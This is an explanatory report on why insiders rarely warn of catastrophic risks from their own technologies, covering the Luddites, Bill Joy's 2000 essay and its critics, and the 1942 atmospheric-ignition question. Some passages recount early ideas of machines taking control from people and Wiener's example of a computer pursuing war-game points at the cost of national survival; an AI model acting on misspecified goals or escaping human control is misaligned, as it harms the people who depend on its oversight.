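# Public distrust of technology and the rarity of catastrophic warnings from insiders

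## Critics of technology and insiders who warn

Distrust of modern technology is common and has a long history, from the English textile workers who smashed knitting frames in the 1810s to present-day worries about artificial intelligence. People who research or build a technology have much less often warned publicly that their own field could kill a large part of humanity. The best-known warning from computing came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who wrote in a 2000 magazine essay that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could lead to human extinction.

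The claim that insiders rarely warn of catastrophe describes AI before 2023 better than it describes AI today. Since then, many people who build AI, including the heads of some leading companies, have warned publicly that it could cause human extinction. Even the earlier quiet does not show that insiders were frightened or complacent, since they may have had nothing to warn about.

### What outside critics have objected to

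The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the Midlands and North of England, who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. The modern meaning of "Luddite", a person who hates technology, fits them badly. They first smashed frames under the name "Ludd" on 11 March 1811, in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). Employers there used wide knitting frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into stockings instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. They also hired "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Wages fell, and shoddy stockings damaged the trade's reputation. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked the shearing frames that made much of their skill unnecessary.

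In a declaration of 1 January 1812, reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters vowed to destroy frames that made "spurious articles", whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, or whose workmen were not paid in coin of the realm. Owners who met these terms had no reason to worry. Binfield said in Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines."

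Other historians agree. Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay *The machine breakers*, argued that the Midlands Luddites broke frames to put pressure on employers and had no special hostility to machines. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, makes a similar point about the waves of machine-breaking that swept England up to 1830, in which protesters tended to challenge machinery's effects on labour rather than innovation itself. Binfield also cites the fact that the movement faded after the government lifted wartime restrictions on trade, food prices eased and some employers made concessions on wages. That is weaker evidence than the declaration, because repression could have ended the protests without resolving the grievance. The government was also sending in spies and soldiers, and according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* it hanged 17 men after a special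 court sat at York in January 1813.

The Luddites' grievances went beyond pay. The journalist Brian Merchant, in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, describes a fear that factory work would end workers' autonomy and leave them subservient to bosses. Twentieth-century critics made that loss of freedom their main subject. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, published *The Technological Society* in French in 1954. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter on his work, defines his term "technique" as the rational method for reaching an organisation's goals as efficiently as the technology of the day allows. The term covers advertising, police administration and industrial psychology as well as machines.

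In *The Technological Society*, Ellul feared a comfortable loss of freedom. One of his examples is a brutal police force that arrests people at will. Reformers replace it with a modern one that keeps a complete file on every citizen. The terror ends, and although people can no longer escape the police, they no longer want to. Ellul called this kind of relief "technical anesthesia," whose purpose is "to render unnoticeable the disadvantages that other techniques have created."

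Ellul also believed that there was a way out of the technical society, but that "neither the scientists nor the technicians want any part of any other solution." A psychologist who sees a factory worker suffering from the pace of a machine designs a better programme for the worker's life, which is one more technique. On this account, insiders stay quiet because they see every problem as a technical fault that their own methods will fix. The hypothesis is serious but thinly supported, since Ellul quotes only one author at length, A. Sargent, and declares him representative of most technicians.

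Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology and cities, asked who controls a technology. He distinguished authoritarian technology, which is powerful and centred on large systems, from democratic technology. P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics* reproduces his definition of democratic technology as small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer. Mumford's standard was political, and his *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) took the central principle of democracy to be that what all people have in common ranks above the claims of any organisation or group. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, also made freedom a main theme of his 1995 manifesto.

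Extinction did come up in this tradition. Mumford criticized nuclear weapons as early as 1946, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford*, and his 1960 essay is titled *The morals of extermination*. But nuclear weapons are an unusual case. Their purpose is to kill, and Hiroshima had already shown everyone what they do, so outsiders could fear them without knowing any physics. With a virus in a laboratory or an unreleased AI model, the people doing the work may be the only ones who can see a danger early, so it matters whether they would warn others.

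### Insiders, catastrophe, voice and exit

In this report, an insider is someone who researches or builds the technology in question, or did until recently. An outside critic objects to a technology, or to technology in general, without working on it. The Luddites are a borderline case because they knew textile machinery intimately as users but neither designed nor studied it. The label also depends on the technology, so Joy was an insider in computing but an outside critic in genetics. Climate scientists have warned loudly and in large numbers, but they are not insiders in this sense because they study a danger that other people's industries produce.

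A catastrophic risk is a chance of death or destruction on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, similarly write of "risks that threaten the whole of humanity, or a large part of it." An engineer who reports a faulty aircraft door or a chemist who exposes a dangerous drug is not giving a warning of this kind, though either may show great courage. Sundaram and Mani (2025) wrote their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, for the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council. Another 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and lists nuclear weapons, AI, engineered biology and climate change among the human-made threats.

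The word "chance" matters in the definition. Suppose a researcher believes that an experiment has a 1% risk of killing everyone. She expects it to go well, but a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million deaths on average, which is ample reason to speak. If a hundred researchers each gave such a warning about unconnected experiments, and all of them had judged the odds correctly, about 99 of the warnings would be false alarms, meaning warnings of something that does not happen.

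The usual terms for what a worried insider can do come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who introduced them in a 1970 book. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it by communicating, and notes that the two are not mutually exclusive. A scientist who raises a concern at a staff meeting uses voice, one who resigns uses exit, and one who resigns and explains why in a newspaper uses both.

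Hirschman began with customers as well as members of organisations, but the costs of exit and voice look different for someone with a career at stake. In a later article, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally costless unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as typically costly because it takes time, effort and sometimes money. A customer can change brands in a minute, but a virologist who leaves virology gives up a salary, colleagues and years of training that may be worth little elsewhere. She can lose the same things if her employer dismisses her for speaking up. Hirschman also described situations in which the cost of voice becomes a benefit, and this may apply to an insider who gains a public reputation by warning.

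Exit can also hide worry. Hirschman thought it released pressure that might otherwise have produced voice, or complaint from within. If the most anxious members of a laboratory leave quietly for other work, those who remain will look calm, and an observer who asks only them will conclude that people in the field see little danger.

### Three ways for a warning to be rare

A count of public warnings is the outcome of three steps. Some number of insiders see a danger, some of those speak, and some of the speakers get a hearing. The first two steps fix the number of voices:

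voices = insiders × share who see a danger × share of those who speak

Multiplying the result by the share of speakers who get a hearing gives the number of warnings that the public ever learns of.

A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Two fields have 1,000 experts each, and in both, five people have publicly warned of a catastrophe.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
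| Experts who see a danger | 50 | 500 |
| Share of those who speak | 10% | 1% |
| Public voices | 5 | 5 |
| Public voices if half of the worried experts spoke | 25 | 250 |

A newspaper reader cannot tell the two fields apart, but warnings are rare in each for different reasons. In Field A, 950 experts see no danger. They may be right, or their training and interests may keep them from seeing it, but a law protecting people who speak out would add only a few warnings. In Field B, half the profession is worried, and 495 people are keeping their concerns to themselves. Possible reasons for their silence include fear of losing their jobs, contractual restrictions, and the belief that speaking would achieve nothing.

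Uneven attention can also distort the count of insiders who warn. If editors and officials notice only one of the five, the public remembers only one person who warned, in either field. Historians who start from the famous names repeat that mistake.

The formula simplifies in some respects. Seeing a danger is a matter of degree, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Fields A and B could even be the same field measured at two cut-offs, if 50 of its experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% and 500 put it above 1%. The shares can also change, since one person's warning may make the next person readier to speak. And some warnings may come from people who do not see much danger. An article in Undark makes this charge about AI, arguing that "Doomsaying is great marketing" because calling a product powerful enough to end humanity also implies that it is important and worth funding before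 China gets there. If the charge is correct, the number of warnings could rise without a rise in fear.

The rarity of insider warnings does not show whether a danger is real. Most fields, such as bridge engineering, have no global catastrophe to warn of, so silence there is unsurprising. Silence is harder to interpret in fields where some experts do see a threat. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because the scenario rests on dubious assumptions about how intelligence and technology develop, such a system would face many physical limits, and researchers would have several chances to intervene. If that is right, the builders who say nothing about extinction are showing good judgement, but if it is wrong, their silence looks like a failure. Only evidence about the danger itself can show which reading is correct.

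### What the evidence can show

Surveys of the public test only the first half of the claim, that distrust is widespread. An anonymous survey of experts is the most direct way to measure how many insiders see a danger, because experts risk almost nothing by answering one. In the invented example, it would show whether 5% or 50% of experts were worried, and dividing the number who warn publicly by the number who are worried would then give the share who speak out. But the result would be wrong if worried experts were more likely to reply. If all 50 worried experts in Field A returned the form and only 150 of the other 950 did, the survey would find that 25% of the field sees a danger, five times the true figure.

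Case histories let a historian trace steps that surveys miss, from a scientist's first private worry to a public warning and the reply it drew. But people who spoke out leave more records than people who said nothing, so famous cases are a poor guide to how many kept quiet. Readers also know how each story ended, which exposes them to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its results instead of by what people knew when they made it. This bias makes a warner look wise or foolish depending on later luck.

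It is easier to learn scientists' reasons by asking them. Hyams and Nathan (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, report on the self-regulation of research, career incentives and the role of moral considerations in scientists' choices. Interviews like these can reveal motives that no questionnaire listed, but they cannot show how common those motives are, and people explaining their own silence have reason to present themselves favorably. Nathan and Hyams also studied policymakers, whom a warning must reach if it is to change much. Participants included UK civil servants and people working for the US Congress and the United Nations.

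Unlike interviewers, experimenters can change one condition at random, such as whether a colleague objects, and see whether more people speak up. But experiments are less realistic, because no ethical experiment puts a participant's career or the world at stake. Contracts and laws are real, but they show only that a barrier or a protection existed. A gag clause, for example, may never silence anyone if the employees who sign it have no complaints.

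Since 2023, AI company staff have raised concerns or resigned in large enough numbers to count, and researchers have surveyed experts in the field about the same danger. Estimates of who sees the danger and who speaks about it can therefore come from one period, unlike estimates from the older cases, which are scattered across decades.

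## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and the replies to it

Bill Joy had worked with computers for about 25 years when Wired ran his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* as its cover story in April 2000. He studied at Michigan and Berkeley before starting Sun Microsystems in 1982, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011). At Berkeley he led the design of a version of the Unix operating system that became standard in research and teaching. At Sun he was chief scientist and helped create the programming language Java. As a founder of the company, he had less to fear from an employer than most people in the industry. From 1997 he also co-chaired the committee that advised the US president on information technology, according to Dixon's *Our Technological Future* (2000).

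### How Joy came to worry

Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, was telling the philosopher John Searle that technical progress would speed up and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

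Joy was most troubled by a passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage describes two possible outcomes if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. People may let the machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide." Or a small elite may keep control of the machines and find that it no longer needs everyone else, in which case it might exterminate them or keep them as contented domestic animals. Readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written this. One of his bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the bombings criminally insane, but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage."

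He found similar material in a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though governments might delay this with taxes. But Moravec welcomed a robotic future. "We will turn into robots," he told Chaudhry (2000) for *Valley to Bill Joy*, calling this both inevitable and desirable. An insider can therefore foresee the end of humanity as we know it and issue no warning, because he does not regard it as a loss.

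Joy's own silence during the 1990s had a different cause. He had raised the ethics of nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, at a conference in 1989. Physicists then persuaded him that it might not work soon, or at all, and he went back to writing software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the old warnings and found them far more alarming, because he now expected the hazard to arrive within his lifetime.

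### The argument for giving up some research

Joy's argument starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a robot or a nanobot (a molecule-sized machine) might copy itself and spread out of control. From genetics he feared a "white plague," a man-made disease that kills selectively, like the one in a Frank Herbert novel. From nanotechnology he feared what specialists called "gray goo." Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, had described artificial bacteria that might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days."

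Nuclear weapons required rare materials, protected information and large facilities, so only states could build them. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would in time require little besides knowledge. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, after doubling in power every eighteen months for thirty years. Companies were developing these technologies for sale, so the tools would reach everybody. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that he worried about "crazy people" designing diseases on their own computers, not about the companies, whose dangerous laboratories a government could conceivably manage.

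Joy then ruled out the alternatives. Drexler had proposed defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system, but Joy thought they might attack the living world they were meant to protect, as some immune disorders attack the body. He thought emigrating into space would abandon most of humanity and might carry the danger along. He therefore proposed "relinquishment," which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, and engineers brave enough to expose violations "even at high personal cost."

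Several parts of Joy's essay are weak. He combined two arguments that need separate answers. A plague released by one angry biologist requires cheap tools and either malice or an accident. Displacement of humanity through competition with robots, as in Moravec's account, requires neither malice nor small groups, so a ban aimed at rogue individuals would not prevent it.

Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough to make weapons of mass destruction was also a forecast. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Joy could reply that better tools will one day replace laboratory skill, but in 2000 he could not show when. His precedent for relinquishment, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, is also flawed, because the Soviet Union signed it and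 then ran a large secret germ weapons programme for years.

Joy had no measurement of the risk. He cited personal judgements by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who saw "a better than even chance of making it through." Kurzweil was the optimist in the debate, but his words are compatible with a chance of disaster of almost one in two.

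### Joy and Kaczynski

Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, appeared in The Washington Post in September 1995, after he offered to stop killing if a newspaper printed it. His brother recognised the ideas and alerted the authorities. The manifesto overlaps with Joy's essay on only a few points.

| | Joy | Kaczynski |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Mass death or extinction | Loss of freedom and of meaningful effort |
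| Technology so far | Greatly improved people's lives | A disaster for the human race |
| Grounds | Trends in computing, talks with scientists, experience of unreliable software | A theory of human needs and of how industrial society works |
| What to give up | The most dangerous lines of research | The whole industrial system |
| Means | Treaties, inspections, professional ethics | Revolution; his own bombs killed three people |

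Joy and Kaczynski both thought that people could drift into dependence on machines without anyone choosing it, and that commercial or technical momentum could override what people want. Both distrusted the assurance that society would adapt. Joy had reached these views through engineers' forecasts, which later events could prove wrong. Kaczynski argued mainly from what he called the "power process," a supposed human need to set goals and reach them by one's own effort, and no technical result could have refuted that argument.

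Joy and Kaczynski disagreed most sharply about whether technology comes in separable parts. Kaczynski held that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad, because advanced medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy. He concluded that the whole system had to go. He accepted in the manifesto that a sudden collapse would kill many people, since the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. Joy wanted to prevent mass death, so he needed the parts to be separable. Kurzweil, who defended technical progress, agreed with Kaczynski that they were not, but concluded that society should keep nearly everything.

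The two men also got public attention in different ways. Kaczynski wrote that he had killed people to get his message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression. Joy already had a reputation, and a magazine ran his essay as its cover story.

### Whether the machines could exist

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, denied that gray goo was possible. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, began with arithmetic showing that nanobots would be useless for making things in bulk, and harmless to the biosphere, unless they could copy themselves. A machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, which contain some 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if the machine consisted of a billion atoms,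 it could copy itself in a second. After 60 doublings there would be 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, machines, which together could assemble the 12 grams in under a thousandth of a second.

Smalley then gave two reasons why such a machine, which Drexler called an assembler, could not work. The first was the problem of "fat fingers." To control a chemical reaction, the machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be sticky. They would bond to the atoms they carried and be unable to let go.

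Drexler replied in open letters and a 2003 exchange in Chemical & Engineering News that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would press reactive molecules together in the right position, and he cited the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build things precisely. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make a limited range of materials that excludes steel and silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use outside water, and Drexler gave no worked example that satisfied him.

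Smalley had the stronger practical argument. Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about 20 years, but more than 26 years later nobody has built a general-purpose one. Drexler also moved away from the scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators and that nobody would build one by accident. But Smalley's chemical objections don't apply to the rest of Joy's case. Germs already replicate in water without nanotechnology, and a superintelligent computer does not need to copy its own hardware atom by atom.

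The quarrel also hurt Drexler, who had warned of the dangers of nanotechnology 14 years before Joy did. Smalley, a Nobel laureate in Drexler's own field, ended by accusing him and his circle of having scared children.

### Whether society has brakes

The fullest reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley who advised Xerox's research centre. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused Joy of tunnel vision, the habit of predicting the future from a technology alone. In 1940 a physicist named Langer had promised family rockets and household uranium power. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then because of costs, technical problems, protest and regulation.

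Brown and Duguid's best historical example was Thomas Malthus, who feared human population growth much as Joy feared self-replicating technologies. Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years while food grew by a fixed amount in each such period. Over two centuries, population would multiply by 256 and food by only nine. The population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, because agriculture improved and families in industrial cities had fewer children. Brown and Duguid added that Malthus's mistake did harm by helping to justify repressive laws against the poor.

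They applied the lesson to biotechnology, where protesters, regulators and shoppers had nearly halted an industry that seemed unstoppable. This is good evidence that public pressure can restrain companies, which have customers to lose, but poor evidence that it would restrain Joy's lone biologist. They also argued that a virus must not be too efficient, or it will kill its hosts and die out. That holds for a virus that kills quickly, but HIV, before effective treatment, killed nearly everyone it infected and still spread around the world because its carriers lived for years.

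On robots, they cited a conference at MIT in 2000 where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from that time about what the rest of the field thought. It suggests that most roboticists saw no danger to report, but the evidence is weak because a single collective score can hide a worried minority.

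They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, command of language or common sense of a five-year-old. Language models have since made much of that claim outdated. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute, did not think that society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since invested far more than that in AI.

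Brown and Duguid argued that a warning may prove wrong because people listened to it, and they hoped this would happen to Joy's. If it did, his warning would later look like a false alarm.

### Whether anyone could stop

Kurzweil accepted more of Joy's case than any other prominent critic. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending the feasibility of Joy's scenarios, and that routine laboratories would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. He rejected Joy's remedy of giving up broad fields such as nanotechnology, because it would deprive sick people of treatments and drive the work underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would do it. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment, or would design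 replicating machines to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server.

He offered computer viruses as an encouraging test. They had appeared within a few decades, people had feared that they would destroy the networks, and defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefits. He admitted that software viruses rarely kill, but thought that lethal threats would provoke a stronger response. The comparison also fails because programmers learned to defend networks by surviving thousands of attacks, while a pandemic that could kill most of humanity may leave no second attempt to learn from.

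Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, put the objection about rivals more bluntly, telling Chaudhry that relinquishment was impossible, and foolish given that other countries might develop the technology. This race argument holds that stopping is pointless or harmful because less careful rivals would carry on. Max More, a futurist philosopher, added in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that enforcing a worldwide ban would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia." The Soviet germ programme supports their objections. Joy answered that people can choose their laws and institutions, and that calling a technology inevitable is a way of avoiding the choice. That may be right as ethics, but it does not explain how to detect violations of a ban.

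Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for advanced computing in the United States, said he disagreed with most of Joy's analysis. He gave few reasons, but he asked why Joy had singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics when computing, the field both men were closest to, already raised hard questions about privacy and tracking. Karin still welcomed the essay, because he believed that people who develop a technology have a professional duty to discuss its consequences.

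### The insider in the press

Reporters found the warning newsworthy because of Joy's occupation. Markoff (2000) wrote in The New York Times that Joy was "breaking ranks" with a self-congratulatory industry. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, wrote in The Washington Post that the prediction was striking because it came from "a man who invented much of" the technology. Reuters called the essay a rare cry of caution. Within five days, Joy was on NPR, CNN, Good Morning America and four other broadcasters, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*.

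The label was only partly accurate, since Joy was an insider only in computing. Faster computers were essential to his argument, but he wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Joy told Garreau that he meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. That was an odd model for relinquishment, since Einstein had asked for faster research.

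Joy's standing brought him attention more than agreement. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000), Peter Trei, an engineer at the security company RSA, urged people to take the essay seriously because Joy had "reputation capital to burn." Trei also told Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) that the essay was "manna from heaven" for those who wanted tighter control over people. The association with Kaczynski also distracted readers. The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's rivals, had seized on the quotation from him.

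Wired printed 85 responses to Joy's essay in July 2000. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a technology enthusiast who had expected readers to attack Joy wrote that he was disappointed to find most of them favourable. The editors had chosen the letters, and many of the admirers worked outside technology. Opinion was mixed among those who built things. Harold Kroto, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Smalley, wrote that he shared Joy's apprehension. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, thought new ideas already faced too many obstacles. Rich Gold, a manager at Xerox's research centre, was less worried about robots but wanted to treat genetic engineering as about as dangerous as plutonium. Gold and Joy both came from computing and were both frightened of biology. It may be easier to see the danger in someone else's field, though two people are too few to establish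 a pattern.

### What Joy did afterwards

Joy stayed at Sun for more than three years after the essay appeared. In October 2000 Dixon reported that Joy was speaking publicly on the subject at least once a week. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, wrote to Wired that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking about the issues." Joy told Salon that he was working on making computers more reliable, which he believed did not add to the danger. In Hirschman's terms he used voice, and his employer did not punish him for it.

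Joy left Sun Microsystems in September 2003 and did not link his departure to the essay in his public explanations. Reiss interviewed him that autumn for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), and Joy stood by everything he had written. He had also drafted two books but published neither. The first was a wake-up call that he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he was not satisfied with the remedies in the second. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in January 2005 (Grimes, *Silicon Valley Saga*).

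In October 2005 Joy and his old opponent Kurzweil objected in The New York Times that the US government had published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005, *A recipe for destruction*). According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, they asked for international agreements to limit such publications and for a large programme of defences against new viruses. Joy had by then narrowed his idea of relinquishment to something close to Kurzweil's fine-grained version.

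Few of Joy's colleagues joined him in his warning. Three weeks after publication he told Chaudhry that there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry," and that ordinary people seemed readier to see the point. At a Stanford forum that spring he faced several experts before an audience of about 1,000. One attendee's account, *Hofstadter Symposium*, records that the computer scientist John Koza supported him on relinquishment, while Merkle, Moravec and Kurzweil did not. The essay did not start a warning cascade in computing, meaning a series of warnings in which each one makes the next person readier to speak.

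### Earlier warnings from computing

Markoff wrote that such warnings had until then typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. He was wrong about computing, because some of the field's founders had raised the possibility of losing control of intelligent machines.

Alan Turing, who laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, told a Manchester society in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers," and that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk that year he described the danger as remote, though not astronomically so. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, wrote in Science in 1960 that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. His example was a computer that learns to fight nuclear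 war by playing a war game. It might pursue victory on points at the cost of national survival, so Wiener argued that its makers must be sure the goal they give it is the one they want.

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction," and thought that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping it.

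Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, criticised his own field on moral grounds but did not warn of catastrophe. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not take over work that calls for human judgement and compassion, even if they could do it.

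Turing, Wiener and Good foresaw a catastrophe or the conditions for one, but none of them asked colleagues to stop research on intelligent machines. No such machine existed, so there was little to stop. Their remarks had been largely forgotten by 2000, and Joy did not mention them. He drew instead on Drexler, Moravec, Leslie and two novelists.

### What one case can show

Joy's case shows that computing insiders sometimes do warn, and that employers don't always punish them for it. It is little evidence of what a less protected engineer would have risked, because Joy had helped to found the company and could afford to leave it.

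Joy sent his essay to a few hundred vice presidents, directors and people of similar rank at Sun. He told Salon that about 25 replied, all supporting him. If he sent 300 copies, about 92% of the recipients did not reply. Some may have disagreed but thought it unwise to contradict a founder. Joy raised this possibility and dismissed it because people at Sun tended to question everything. Others may have agreed but seen no use in saying so, or never read such a long essay. Joy wrote in Wired that he did not know "where these people hide their fear," referring to people who knew the dangers and stayed silent. The roboticists at MIT, who rated the danger at zero, may not have been afraid.

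## Two episodes in physics, the atomic bomb and the particle collider

Physicists have at least twice had to work out whether something they were about to do could destroy the Earth. In 1942 the designers of the atomic bomb raised the question themselves and settled it in secret. In 1999 the question came up on a magazine's letters page, about a particle accelerator near New York, and physicists answered in print within months. Both times they concluded that there would be no catastrophe, and none occurred. The bomb's makers also feared nuclear war, with better reason, but wartime secrecy hindered their attempts to voice that fear. Joy's essay treated those attempts as a lesson for computing.

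### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, was already thinking about fusion, in which light atoms join at enormous temperatures. He wanted to use a fission bomb to ignite a much larger fusion bomb, and he asked whether the explosion might ignite the air too. Two nitrogen nuclei in the air can in principle collide, turn into other elements and release energy. If that energy caused enough further collisions, the reaction would spread around the world.

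Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, described what followed in a 1991 interview transcribed in journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely." He thought that Teller was quickly convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too once he returned.

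At Los Alamos, Teller had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. Very hot air gains energy from nitrogen reactions and loses it when its electrons emit radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming that every collision between nuclei would produce a reaction.

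Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures thousands of times higher than at the centre of the Sun. In a comment printed in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein says the physicists found this figure uncomfortably low given the uncertainties.

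No bomb could have reached that point. It would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which by the report's figures for bomb energy would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. In a ball that large, escaping radiation would also carry off more energy by colliding with hot electrons, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton. Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

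### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in The American Weekly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passages. Compton told her that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By her account he had resolved to stop if the chance of vaporising the Earth proved to be more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. (Horgan's articles give the odds as one in three million, which is a slip.)

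Bethe rejected the story when H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived it in 1975. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, adding that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The physics supports Bethe. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, re-examined LA-602 in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and found no estimate of the risk, nor any result from which one could be derived.

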